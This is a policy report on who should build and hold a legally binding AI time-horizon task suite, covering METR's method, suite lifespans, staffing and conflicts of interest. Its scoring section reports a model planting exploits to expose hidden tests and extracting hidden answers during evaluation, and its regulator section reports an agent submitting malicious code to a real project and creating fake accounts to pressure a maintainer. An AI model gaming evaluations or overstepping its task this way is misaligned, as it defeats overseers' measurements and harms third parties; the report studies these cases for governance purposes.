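# Who should build and hold a legally binding AI task suite: a regulator, contractors, a standards body or an international consortium

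## What is a legally binding task suite, and what must its custodian do?

A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks, with scoring rules and human completion times, that researchers use to measure AI agents. An agent here is a language model that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a command line, without human guidance. Researchers use its successes and failures to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by human completion time, at which the agent should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a software job that takes a skilled engineer two hours.

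Until now the figure has mostly informed researchers, forecasters and journalists. Some proposals for regulating AI would give it legal force. For instance, a developer whose model exceeded a set horizon would have to tighten its security or ask permission before release. A *binding suite* is one whose result triggers a legal duty, permission or prohibition, and its *custodian* is the body accountable for how it is built, kept secret, used and renewed.

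No law in force appears to work this way. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, has summarized the main rules for frontier developers: California's SB 53, the EU Code of Practice, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers based on the computing power used in training (more than 10²⁶ operations), and its heavier duties also depend on annual revenue. The New York and Illinois acts don't take effect until January 2027, and New York's also uses revenue. The EU's AI Act, which the Code of Practice spells out in more detail, comes closest. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission may also designate a model after weighing evidence that includes benchmark results and the model's level of autonomy, though no particular score triggers a duty.

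The choice of custodian matters because a model's time horizon depends on which tasks somebody decided to write. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, contrast this statistical estimate with the Keeling Curve, the long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, a gas that anyone with the right instruments can measure. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of the older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. The differences came mainly from the new mix of tasks and from random variation between runs, and METR points out that the new estimates mostly fall inside the old margins of error. Even so, if a law had applied to models with horizons above three hours, the revision would have brought GPT-5 under it.

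### From tasks to a number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025 by a METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), introduced the method. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes. The team wanted one scale for systems built years apart, and used human working time. As co-author David Rein explained on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an ordinary benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty and models soon reach the top of its scale. Anyone tracking progress over several years therefore had to compare different tests by feel.

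The tasks range from trivial ones to a full day's work. In one of the shortest, the agent identifies which of several files probably holds a password. In a mid-length task, it writes a script of twenty or thirty lines to process a small table of data, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. In one of the hardest, it must repair a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside it) have been scrambled, which takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours. Every task comes with written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that marks it.

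METR then pays people to do the same tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these contractors work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. Each task typically gets about four attempts. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow worker. For example, successes in two hours and eight hours give four hours, where an ordinary average would give five. Leaving out the failures loses information about difficulty, since a task that half the experts fail is presumably harder than one they all finish, even if the successful times are the same. Rein concedes this in the AXRP interview, and thinks that making good use of the failures would take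 more people per task than METR had.

Next, METR's staff fit the model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages the back-and-forth, and adjust the scaffold on a small practice set to remove spurious failures. Then they launch six independent runs on each task in a larger test set, roughly a thousand runs in all. These could in principle finish in a day, but METR allows at least one to two weeks for each evaluation because machines fail, some tasks need repair and reviewers have to check for cheating.

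What remains is curve fitting. For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian write as

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the human time of a task and p is the agent's chance of success on it. The number α rises with the agent's general ability, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes, α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. With the same values, the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes, and the agent has a 24% chance of success on an eight-hour task. Legislators would therefore have to specify the success rate as well as the length, because the same agent can have a horizon of about two hours at one success rate and under half an hour at another.

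Two misreadings of the horizon are common enough to cause trouble in a statute. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs; agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so it doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on each one. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's own horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

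### METR's suite and where it gives out

Version 1.1, the January 2026 revision, has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks. It removed 15 and changed 53, generally because a description had confused people, the scoring program had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The tasks fall into 79 families of related problems, and the fitting gives less weight to the large families so that they do not dominate the result.

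The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the smaller version, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, one fewer than before, and the rest have estimates. Across the whole suite, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The suite is therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which are the ones a regulator would care about. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she had joined METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A legal threshold of 24 hours would have fallen well inside that range. By May 2026 METR was warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

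Those intervals leave out error in the human times, because METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without that assumption, and the confidence intervals grew by only 14%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary spread between workers, would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, so the trend is much more reliable than any single measurement. That helps with forecasting, but a statute would bind a firm on the basis of a single measurement.

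Even if time horizons were measured perfectly, equal proportional increases in them would not represent equal gains in capability. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed that range some time ago, but there could be another flat stretch among week-long tasks, where there is little data to reveal it.

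The custodian, or whoever instructs it, must also choose which work the suite should represent. METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and mostly about software, and METR expects horizons on all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on jobs inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which relies on a separate capabilities index, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference between well-specified tasks and everyday office work. A law aimed at what AI can do in ordinary employment would need different tasks from a law aimed at cyberattacks or automated AI research.

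METR introduced its second-generation suite in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that no program can mark (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. On the tasks that a program can mark, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now reach about a work week, and the frontier horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who takes the figures from The Information. A 40-hour work week is two and a half times the point at which version 1.1 became unreliable. The new suite has a higher ceiling, but most of its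 human times are estimates, and the scores on open-ended tasks are the opinions of METR's own staff.

### The seven jobs

A research group may skip a model, hold back a result or drop a number it no longer trusts. METR says openly that it lacks the capacity to test everything and that it publishes a time horizon only when it can stand behind the estimate. By the summer of 2026 it had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A statutory custodian would have a deadline and a company waiting for the result. It would have seven jobs.

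1. Design. The custodian decides what kinds of work the suite covers, and writes the tasks and the programs that mark them. METR admits that it updated its pool without rigid selection criteria and so probably shifted the difficulty slightly. A binding suite would need its selection rule in writing before anyone picked a task.
2. Human baselining. The custodian recruits skilled people, times them, and settles what to do about failed attempts and about tasks that nobody finishes.
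3. Storage. Private tasks are those whose content the custodian keeps from the public and from the firms it tests. Any route by which that content reaches a developer or its training data is a leak.
4. Running. Staff need access to the model, often before release, and the skill to get its best work out of it. The software matters here too. When METR moved its old tasks from its own platform to one that the UK AI Security Institute had developed, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly lower.
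5. Scoring. Reviewers go through the runs, look for cheating and decide what counts as a success.
6. Renewal. The custodian replaces tasks that have leaked, broken or become too easy, and keeps new scores comparable with old ones.
7. Handling disputes. A firm that disagrees with its score needs somebody to hear the complaint and, if the firm is right, to correct the figure. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published measurements. Had the suite been binding, some company might already have delayed a product because of it.

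Scoring nearly decided a result on its own in June 2026. METR (2026) was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than it had seen in any public model on the same scaffold. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The model's horizon then depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts. Research convention treats a cheated run as a failure, which lowers the horizon. Under a binding suite, a lower horizon could mean lighter duties, so a developer might gain from a model that cheats. Yet a model that obtains hidden answers has arguably shown the sort of ability the law was meant to cover. Somebody would have to decide in advance how to count cheated runs, which is as much a legal choice as a technical one.

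### How long a suite lasts

Renewal is the job with the tightest clock, and simple arithmetic shows how tight. Call the ratio between the longest horizon a suite can measure and the present frontier its headroom. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, then

life of the suite = doubling time × log₂(headroom)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a suite with tenfold headroom lasts 3.6 × 3.32, or about 12 months. Public procurement can easily take 24 months from specification to delivery, and in that time the frontier would rise by a factor of 2^(24/3.6), or about a hundred. An agency that specified tenfold headroom at the start would receive the suite about a year after the best models had used up that headroom.

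The result depends on which doubling time holds, and METR's data have given several.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Tenfold headroom lasts | Rise over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, models from 2019 to 2025 | 23 months | 11-fold |
| 4.3 months | METR, version 1.1, models since 2023 | 14 months | 48-fold |
| 3.6 months | Faisal, November 2026 suite | 12 months | 100-fold |
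| 2.9 months | METR, version 1.1, models since 2024 | 10 months | 300-fold |

A two-year procurement would deliver a task suite that was still roughly usable only if the oldest figure held, and that figure describes a slower period. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes a sizable share of computing budgets. The November 2026 figures show no slowdown yet.

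*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady doubling follows almost automatically from the method, because a logistic curve tends to put a new model that solves one more task on the trend line, particularly when METR adds mainly models it expects to set records and developers train for similar tasks. The claim about the method seems overstated. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, the fit does not use release dates, so nothing in the formula makes horizons grow by a constant factor each month. The point about training is harder to dismiss, because if developers train for the kinds of task in the suite, its headroom will shrink faster than their models' general ability grows.

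Version 1.1 of METR's suite lasted less time than the doubling rate predicts. When METR released it, the highest horizon it reported was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the suite turned out to be reliable up to about 16 hours, three times that. At 3.6 months per doubling, it should have lasted a little under six months from December 2025, when METR first listed Opus 4.5. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated", and METR posted the warning about readings above 16 hours on 8 May, less than five months after the listing. METR then added no new model to the chart until the November suite. At the current pace, the frontier horizon would have more than tripled in that gap, and a binding law would have had no usable suite throughout.

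Human baselining makes it hard to build a suite quickly. If a 40-hour horizon grows tenfold, the new tasks will each take one person 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. Four attempts at each of thirty such tasks come to 48,000 hours, about what 24 people work in a year, assuming nobody gives up. If the horizon grows a hundredfold, each task will take 4,000 hours, only a few weeks less than a 24-month procurement. Beyond a certain task length, a custodian will have to rely on estimated human times or find another way to rank difficulty. It will also need a successor suite well under way before the current one enters service.

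### Four candidates and five criteria

Four kinds of body could plausibly build and hold the suite. The regulator that enforces the duty could do so with its own staff. A government could contract the work to evaluation organizations, such as METR or Apollo Research, which test models and sit outside both government and the AI developers. Some laws would license these as independent verification organizations (IVOs). A standards body such as ISO or CEN-CENELEC, which writes technical standards by consensus among its members, could own the suite as it owns a standard. Or a consortium of national AI institutes could hold it jointly, perhaps with each institute keeping a separate share so that no body holds the whole. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

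This report compares the possible custodians on five criteria. Technical capacity is the ability to do the seven jobs well, which depends largely on hiring and keeping people who can write week-long tasks, get the best out of an unfamiliar model and notice when it cheats. A conflict of interest is any stake in the result that could bias it. The obvious example is dependence on the tested firms for money, access or future employment, but a ministry that wants its national champion to pass also has a conflict. Continuity means that the work goes on at the necessary pace through elections, budget cuts and resignations; by the arithmetic above, a custodian that stalled for a year would no longer have a usable suite. Legal accountability means that an affected firm or member of the public can demand reasons for a decision, get an error corrected and know which body is liable for harm. The risk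 of leaks is the chance that a private task reaches a developer or its training data through theft, carelessness or routine testing of a company's model.

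## Could a regulator build and hold the suite itself?

In the simplest arrangement, the agency that enforces the duty would do all seven jobs with its own staff and on government machines.

A publicly funded agency doesn't depend on developers for business, so the most obvious conflict of interest disappears. It can also use national security information, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* counts as an advantage unique to state testers. Someone writing cyberattack tasks, for instance, would benefit from knowing which techniques hostile groups actually use, and intelligence services share that with very few people. A legislature can give a public body the power to demand a model before release and to fine a developer that refuses. A single custodian also keeps the tasks in one place and needs only one list of the people who have seen them.

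No government appears to have one agency that combines experience in testing agents, the legal power to demand models from developers, and the ability to run classified tests. Britain's testers have the longest record of work on agents but cannot require developers to hand over a model. The European Commission has that power but seems to have published little testing of its own. The United States has set up classified testing, but developers take part voluntarily.

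### British testers without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best evidence that a state can do the technical work. In May 2026 it published test results for cyber tasks. Since late 2024, the longest ones that frontier models could finish reliably had been doubling in length every five months. *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), reports that most of the newest models were well above that trend. METR makes much the same kind of measurement, and it moved its tasks to Inspect, the institute's own software platform.

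The institute also works to deadlines like those a statutory tester would face. *Early lessons* describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are surprising, staff spend another week or two working by hand to draw more out of the model. The deepest tests, which involve outside experts and sometimes human trials, take several weeks. A binding suite could likewise run a quick subset of tests on every model and the full set only on models near the threshold. But the institute did not know how often quick tests miss something that slower ones would catch, and a model wrongly cleared at the first tier would escape the legal duty altogether.

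*Early lessons* also judged the science too young for certification, meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe. A horizon threshold requires less, since the agency only has to establish whether a number is above a limit. A bigger problem for a binding suite is the institute's admission that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user could. A tester that falls short in this way reports horizons that are too low, and the developer gets lighter duties than the law intended.

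Money is a smaller problem in Britain than elsewhere. The American center is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million but does not specify the period. In 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and advertised most research posts at between £65,000 and £145,000, far below what frontier developers pay senior researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical people into government anyway.

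They are more worried about access, because the institute depends on the companies' goodwill. They cite a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The institute's quickest tier takes less time than that to complete, so an interruption of this length could use up all the time between a model's completion and its release.

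*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in the country's framework. It says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the public and company assessments of a model disagree. A statute could close the gap by forbidding the release of untested models, which would give developers a reason to hand them over. It would have less force over foreign firms, though, and the committee notes that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China. A developer under pressure at home might launch later in Britain, or not at all. Companies would probably also be less candid with the institute, since they can speak more freely to researchers who cannot punish them.

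Tests of AI agents can also go wrong in ways that embarrass the tester. Narayan's statement names AISI among the organizations that reported agents going beyond their operators' intentions in the summer of 2026. The institute's own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. A regulator in that position would have to investigate both the developer's model and its own conduct, and would need someone else to do at least the second.

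### Continuity in London and Washington

The British and American institutes both grew out of the concern about AI in late 2023. Both have since changed their names and leaders and come under new governments, but these changes affected their testing very differently.

When the British institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security", its emphasis shifted toward crime and national security and away from questions such as bias, but its work on agents continued. The institute has also survived a change of governing party. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Labour prime minister reads aloud from a letter the institute had just sent him and credits the Conservative Rishi Sunak with founding it. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the letter (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), now direct the institute,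 and its budget is growing. No statute protects any of this, which has lasted because successive governments wanted it to.

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, its first director left the next month, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mandate focused on national security and on defending American companies against burdensome foreign rules. It continued testing, and much of its published work is now on Chinese models.

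Events in 2026 did more damage. The center got a new director in April and lost him within days, according to ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*; Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By August members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this will bring the center more money and attention, while others fear that officials will soften or suppress its findings.

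Testing may well have continued privately, but the center had no settled leadership from April to November. At the current pace, the frontier horizon would nearly quadruple in that time, about seven months.

A founding statute would help somewhat, because a president cannot rewrite a mandate that Congress has enacted. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the center into law and authorize its funding. But Congress could still cut the center's annual budget, and the director's post could stay vacant. Multi-year funding and a legal duty to publish would probably help a suite more than protecting the center's name in law.

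### The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, is the closest the US government has come to a binding suite. Under it, a small group of national security agencies must build a classified set of benchmarks for AI models' cyber abilities. A model that exceeds a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers are to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure.

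The order therefore has secret tests, a threshold and a consequence, but it is voluntary, at least on paper. Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* at the end of July that the exact review process was unclear and that there were doubts about whether companies could really decline.

Its weakness is that one official controls too much of the process. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Because the benchmark is classified, nobody outside has the standing and expertise to catch a mistake. Any statistician could check the figures affected by METR's statistical error of March 2026, because both the figures and the method were published. An error in a classified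 benchmark could last for years, and the developer on the wrong side of the threshold might never learn enough to suspect it.

The Federation proposes to put federally funded research centers between the developers and the agencies, which would keep the final decision. These centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work. They take no money from the developers they would assess, and they already have secure buildings and cleared staff. The proposal deals well with dependence on developers, but the centers depend on government sponsors, including some of the agencies whose benchmark they would check. They would be better able to find technical errors than to resist an agency that wanted a particular answer.

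### What the European Commission can demand

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the Commission the strongest formal power of the three. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model when the documents a provider has supplied are not enough to show whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may ask for access through an API (the interface through which outside software queries a model) or by other technical means, including source code. Its request must give the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose such fines.

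Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, including members of the scientific panel. The EU appointed 60 of these experts in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The Act requires them to be independent of AI providers, and their duties include helping to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks. On paper, the Commission already has experts who could help design a binding suite and the power to run it.

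Article 92 is still an imperfect fit for a binding suite, because it is an investigator's power that the AI Office uses case by case, after consulting a board of member states. A binding suite would require routine testing of every model that might be near the threshold, including those nobody has raised an alarm about yet. The Act would probably need an amendment, or at least new implementing rules, before a particular score could trigger a particular duty. And 60 advisers with other jobs cannot replace a permanent team that writes tasks, times people on them and repairs scoring programs all year.

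The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but these included lawyers, economists and industrial policy staff. It hired many of its technical specialists as contract agents, on EU pay scales that start below €5,000 a month. In the same year the Commission put about €9 million of technical work on AI safety out to tender, including an interface for testing agents, so even the regulator with the best legal powers was planning to buy some of its testing ability from outside.

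### The face-recognition precedent

NIST has run secret tests on commercial software for more than two decades. Its face-recognition program is the clearest example of an agency holding a private test set while keeping the trust of the industry it tests.

First NIST publishes the programming interface that every entry must use. A developer compiles its software to fit it, tries the software on a few sample images, encrypts it and sends it in. NIST's staff run the software on their own computers, against photographs from sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police records. The developer never sees these images, and NIST doesn't see how the software works because it receives only compiled code. NIST posts the error rates publicly. It also limits how often a developer may submit, which makes it harder to tune a product by submitting small variations and comparing their scores.

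The method works at scale and has produced results unfavorable to vendors. For a 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. Many of the algorithms produced false matches for some groups at 10 to 100 times the rate for others.

Testing a frontier model reverses the arrangement, because the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets testers send queries. It does so because the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are among its most valuable assets, and running them takes racks of specialized chips. The instructions for every private task therefore go to the developer's servers, along with every file the agent reads during a run that may last days. The agency can forbid the developer to keep logs, but it cannot easily check that the developer complies or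 that the model answering its queries is the one the company plans to sell.

An agency could insist on a copy of the weights and run the model in a government data center. The tasks would then stay with the agency, as the photographs do, but the government would have to buy enough chips to run the model and protect the weights, which would be one of the most attractive targets for theft in the world. The Commission and a developer may one day have to settle whether Article 92's "further appropriate technical means" covers a full copy. A compromise could be to use specialized hardware that keeps a model's owner and its tester from reading each other's data, although using it for the largest models on week-long tasks would be a serious engineering project.

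Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download them, so a government can test them as NIST tests face-recognition software, on machines with no connection to the developer. The AI Security Institute recently evaluated two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A custodian could therefore try new tasks on open models first to find broken instructions and faulty scoring programs. The final test of a closed frontier model would still expose the tasks to its developer.

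Two other differences make the precedent less reassuring. A photograph remains a usable test for years, while a task suite with tenfold headroom lasts about a year. NIST can also use official records to settle whether two pictures show the same person, whereas people have to read through an agent's runs to decide whether it cheated. NIST's program shows that a public agency can keep a secret and treat competitors evenly, but it gives much less evidence that an agency can keep rebuilding the test as fast as a time-horizon law requires.

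### How many people would it take?

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of public audit staff for advanced AI. They counted the staff at American public bodies that oversee audits in other industries, then scaled the numbers to an American AI industry worth $25 billion.

Stein and colleagues' staffing estimates vary widely across the sectors they consider most comparable to advanced AI: 100 to 200 people based on medical devices, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The nuclear estimate comes from multiplying an actual staff of only 40 by more than thirty. The method assumes that staff should grow in proportion to an industry's revenue. Stein and colleagues doubt that assumption and call the result a first, simplistic estimate.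 The AI industry has grown a great deal since 2024, so the same formula would now give much larger numbers, but that growth is no reason to think that testing one model takes more people.

The estimate also covers audits of company governance and security, which a suite's custodian would not have to do. Its assumption that collecting the evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors may be more useful here. A suite covering cyberattacks, biology and automated AI research would then need as many as 36 people to test one model, and more if two companies released models in the same month. It would also need task writers, engineers and security staff. A permanent team of 100 to 200 seems a reasonable guess for a large jurisdiction, but the true number is unknown because nobody has run a binding suite.

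If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, 200 of them would cost $50 million a year, which is less than the British institute's whole budget but five times the American center's. Human baselining for thirty ten-week tasks would take 48,000 hours and add $4.8 million at $100 an hour, nearly half of what the American center gets in a year. Model time is also expensive. One METR investigation in 2026 used about $400,000 worth of API credits, according to Stan.

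These sums are small for a national government, so recruitment is the harder limit. US federal pay scales cap most salaries at a little under $200,000, and the people who can write week-long machine-learning tasks are the ones AI developers most want to hire. An agency can offer a public purpose and an early look at the most advanced models, and AISI's record suggests that this is enough to recruit a team of about a hundred. It is much less certain that it would attract several hundred people in several countries at once.

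California's SB 53 avoids the problem by asking less of the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies design and document their own safeguards under the law because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies check what they report. This division saves the state many salaries, but it would not work for a private task suite, because a company that ran the test itself would see the tasks.

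### An agency's own conflicts of interest

An agency can be independent of developers and still not be neutral. The government that employs its testers usually also wants a successful AI industry, and sometimes the same officials are responsible for both testing AI and promoting the industry.

Britain, the EU and the United States each promote AI as well as overseeing it. The British budget package that gave AISI its extra £120 million also put £60 million more into a fund that invests in British AI companies. It announced a biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The EU's AI Office has to promote the development and use of AI in Europe while enforcing the rules. In the United States, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. When CAISI reported in September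 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, the Commerce Secretary presented the finding as proof of American dominance. Even if the measurements were sound, a Chinese company facing a legal threshold in the United States would have had little reason to trust them.

Bias of this kind would be hard to detect in a time horizon because the staff could introduce it without falsifying anything. They could spend three weeks getting the best out of a foreign model and three days on a domestic one, or count a doubtful run as cheating in one case and as success in another. Each choice would look like ordinary technical judgment, and outsiders couldn't compare the choices because the tasks would be secret.

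The traditional remedy is to have separate agencies promote and regulate an industry. Congress did this for nuclear power in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The same principle would keep the suite out of any department that also funds or champions AI companies. This would help with a department's loyalty to the companies it promotes, but not with pressure from the head of government, as the White House's request to withhold models from Britain shows.

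Rules fixed in advance would constrain the staff more directly. The law could require the agency to give every model the same number of preparation hours, to have doubtful runs reviewed by staff who do not know which model produced them, and to publish its rule on cheating before the first test. Outsiders could also check the scoring fairly soon, because the suite is short-lived and the agency can publish most of the tasks and the old runs once it retires a set. They would find any bias a year late and could not check the tasks too dangerous to release, but an agency that expects this inspection has good reason to treat every model alike.

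## Could evaluation organizations do the work under contract?

Organizations outside government have done much of the published work on long agent tasks, and many of their researchers would probably turn down a civil service job. A contract would let the state use their skills anyway. The regulator would then need only enough technical staff to write a good specification and check the results, perhaps a few dozen people instead of a few hundred. But it would depend on an organization that can run out of money, change owners or lose the next competition for the contract.

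### Who can write week-long tasks?

METR appears to have tracked time horizons on tasks it has timed people doing for longer than any other organization outside government. HCAST, the largest collection in its first suite, came with 563 timed human attempts totaling more than 1,500 hours. Baselining thirty ten-week tasks would still be a big step for METR, because it would take about thirty times as much human work as HCAST did.

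METR is also small, with a few dozen staff in 2025. In the winter when its suite neared saturation, it was hiring heavily and also studying automated monitoring of agents, models' ability to tamper with evaluations, and how much AI speeds up programmers. A contract with statutory deadlines would limit its freedom to switch between projects or skip a model, so METR might refuse the contract, or accept only if it could set up a separate team.

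Its peers cover parts of the field. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers or pursue hidden aims. Irregular, a security company, builds simulated networks for models to attack, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly private mathematics problems. Each could contribute tasks to a binding suite, but none has shown that it could do all seven of the custodian's jobs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests allowing a consortium or specialist subcontractors where no single organization has enough expertise, with one lead organization accountable. That seems the most realistic way to cover cyberattacks, biology and AI research in one suite.

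Larger firms are entering the field too. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. A consultancy can supply project managers and secure offices quickly. It would have more trouble finding people who can write a ten-week machine-learning task, because there are few qualified evaluators and many of them work for the developers. Developers also buy agent tasks as training material, and this trade is growing. The companies that sell these tasks may well employ more task writers than METR does, but their main customers are the firms that the suite would test.

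### Contract, grant or licence

A government can engage these organizations through a procurement contract, a grant or a licence, and the choice largely settles who owns the tasks.

Under a procurement contract, the government specifies what it is buying and can set ownership in the terms. The default clause in US federal contracts gives the government unlimited rights to use data first produced under the contract, but doesn't by itself stop the contractor from using the same data elsewhere. A contractor could in principle write a private task for the regulator and then sell it to a developer. A binding suite would need the stricter standard clause for "special works", which forbids the contractor to use or release such data without written permission.

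In 2025 the European Commission split a €9 million tender for this kind of work into six lots. Five each covered one group of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth was for software the AI Office could use to run tests of agents. A biology group could therefore bid without knowing about cyberattacks, and one contractor's failure need not stop the others. But the average lot was only about €1.5 million, roughly a third of what it would cost to baseline thirty ten-week tasks.

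Under the Commission's standard terms for service contracts, the EU owns what a contractor produces specifically for it. The contractor keeps whatever it already had and grants the EU a licence to use it. An organization like METR would bring tasks, human completion times and scaffolds developed over years. Unless the contract provided otherwise, the regulator would own the new tasks but only have a licence to use the old ones. The testing platform is less of a concern because METR already uses Inspect, which is open-source.

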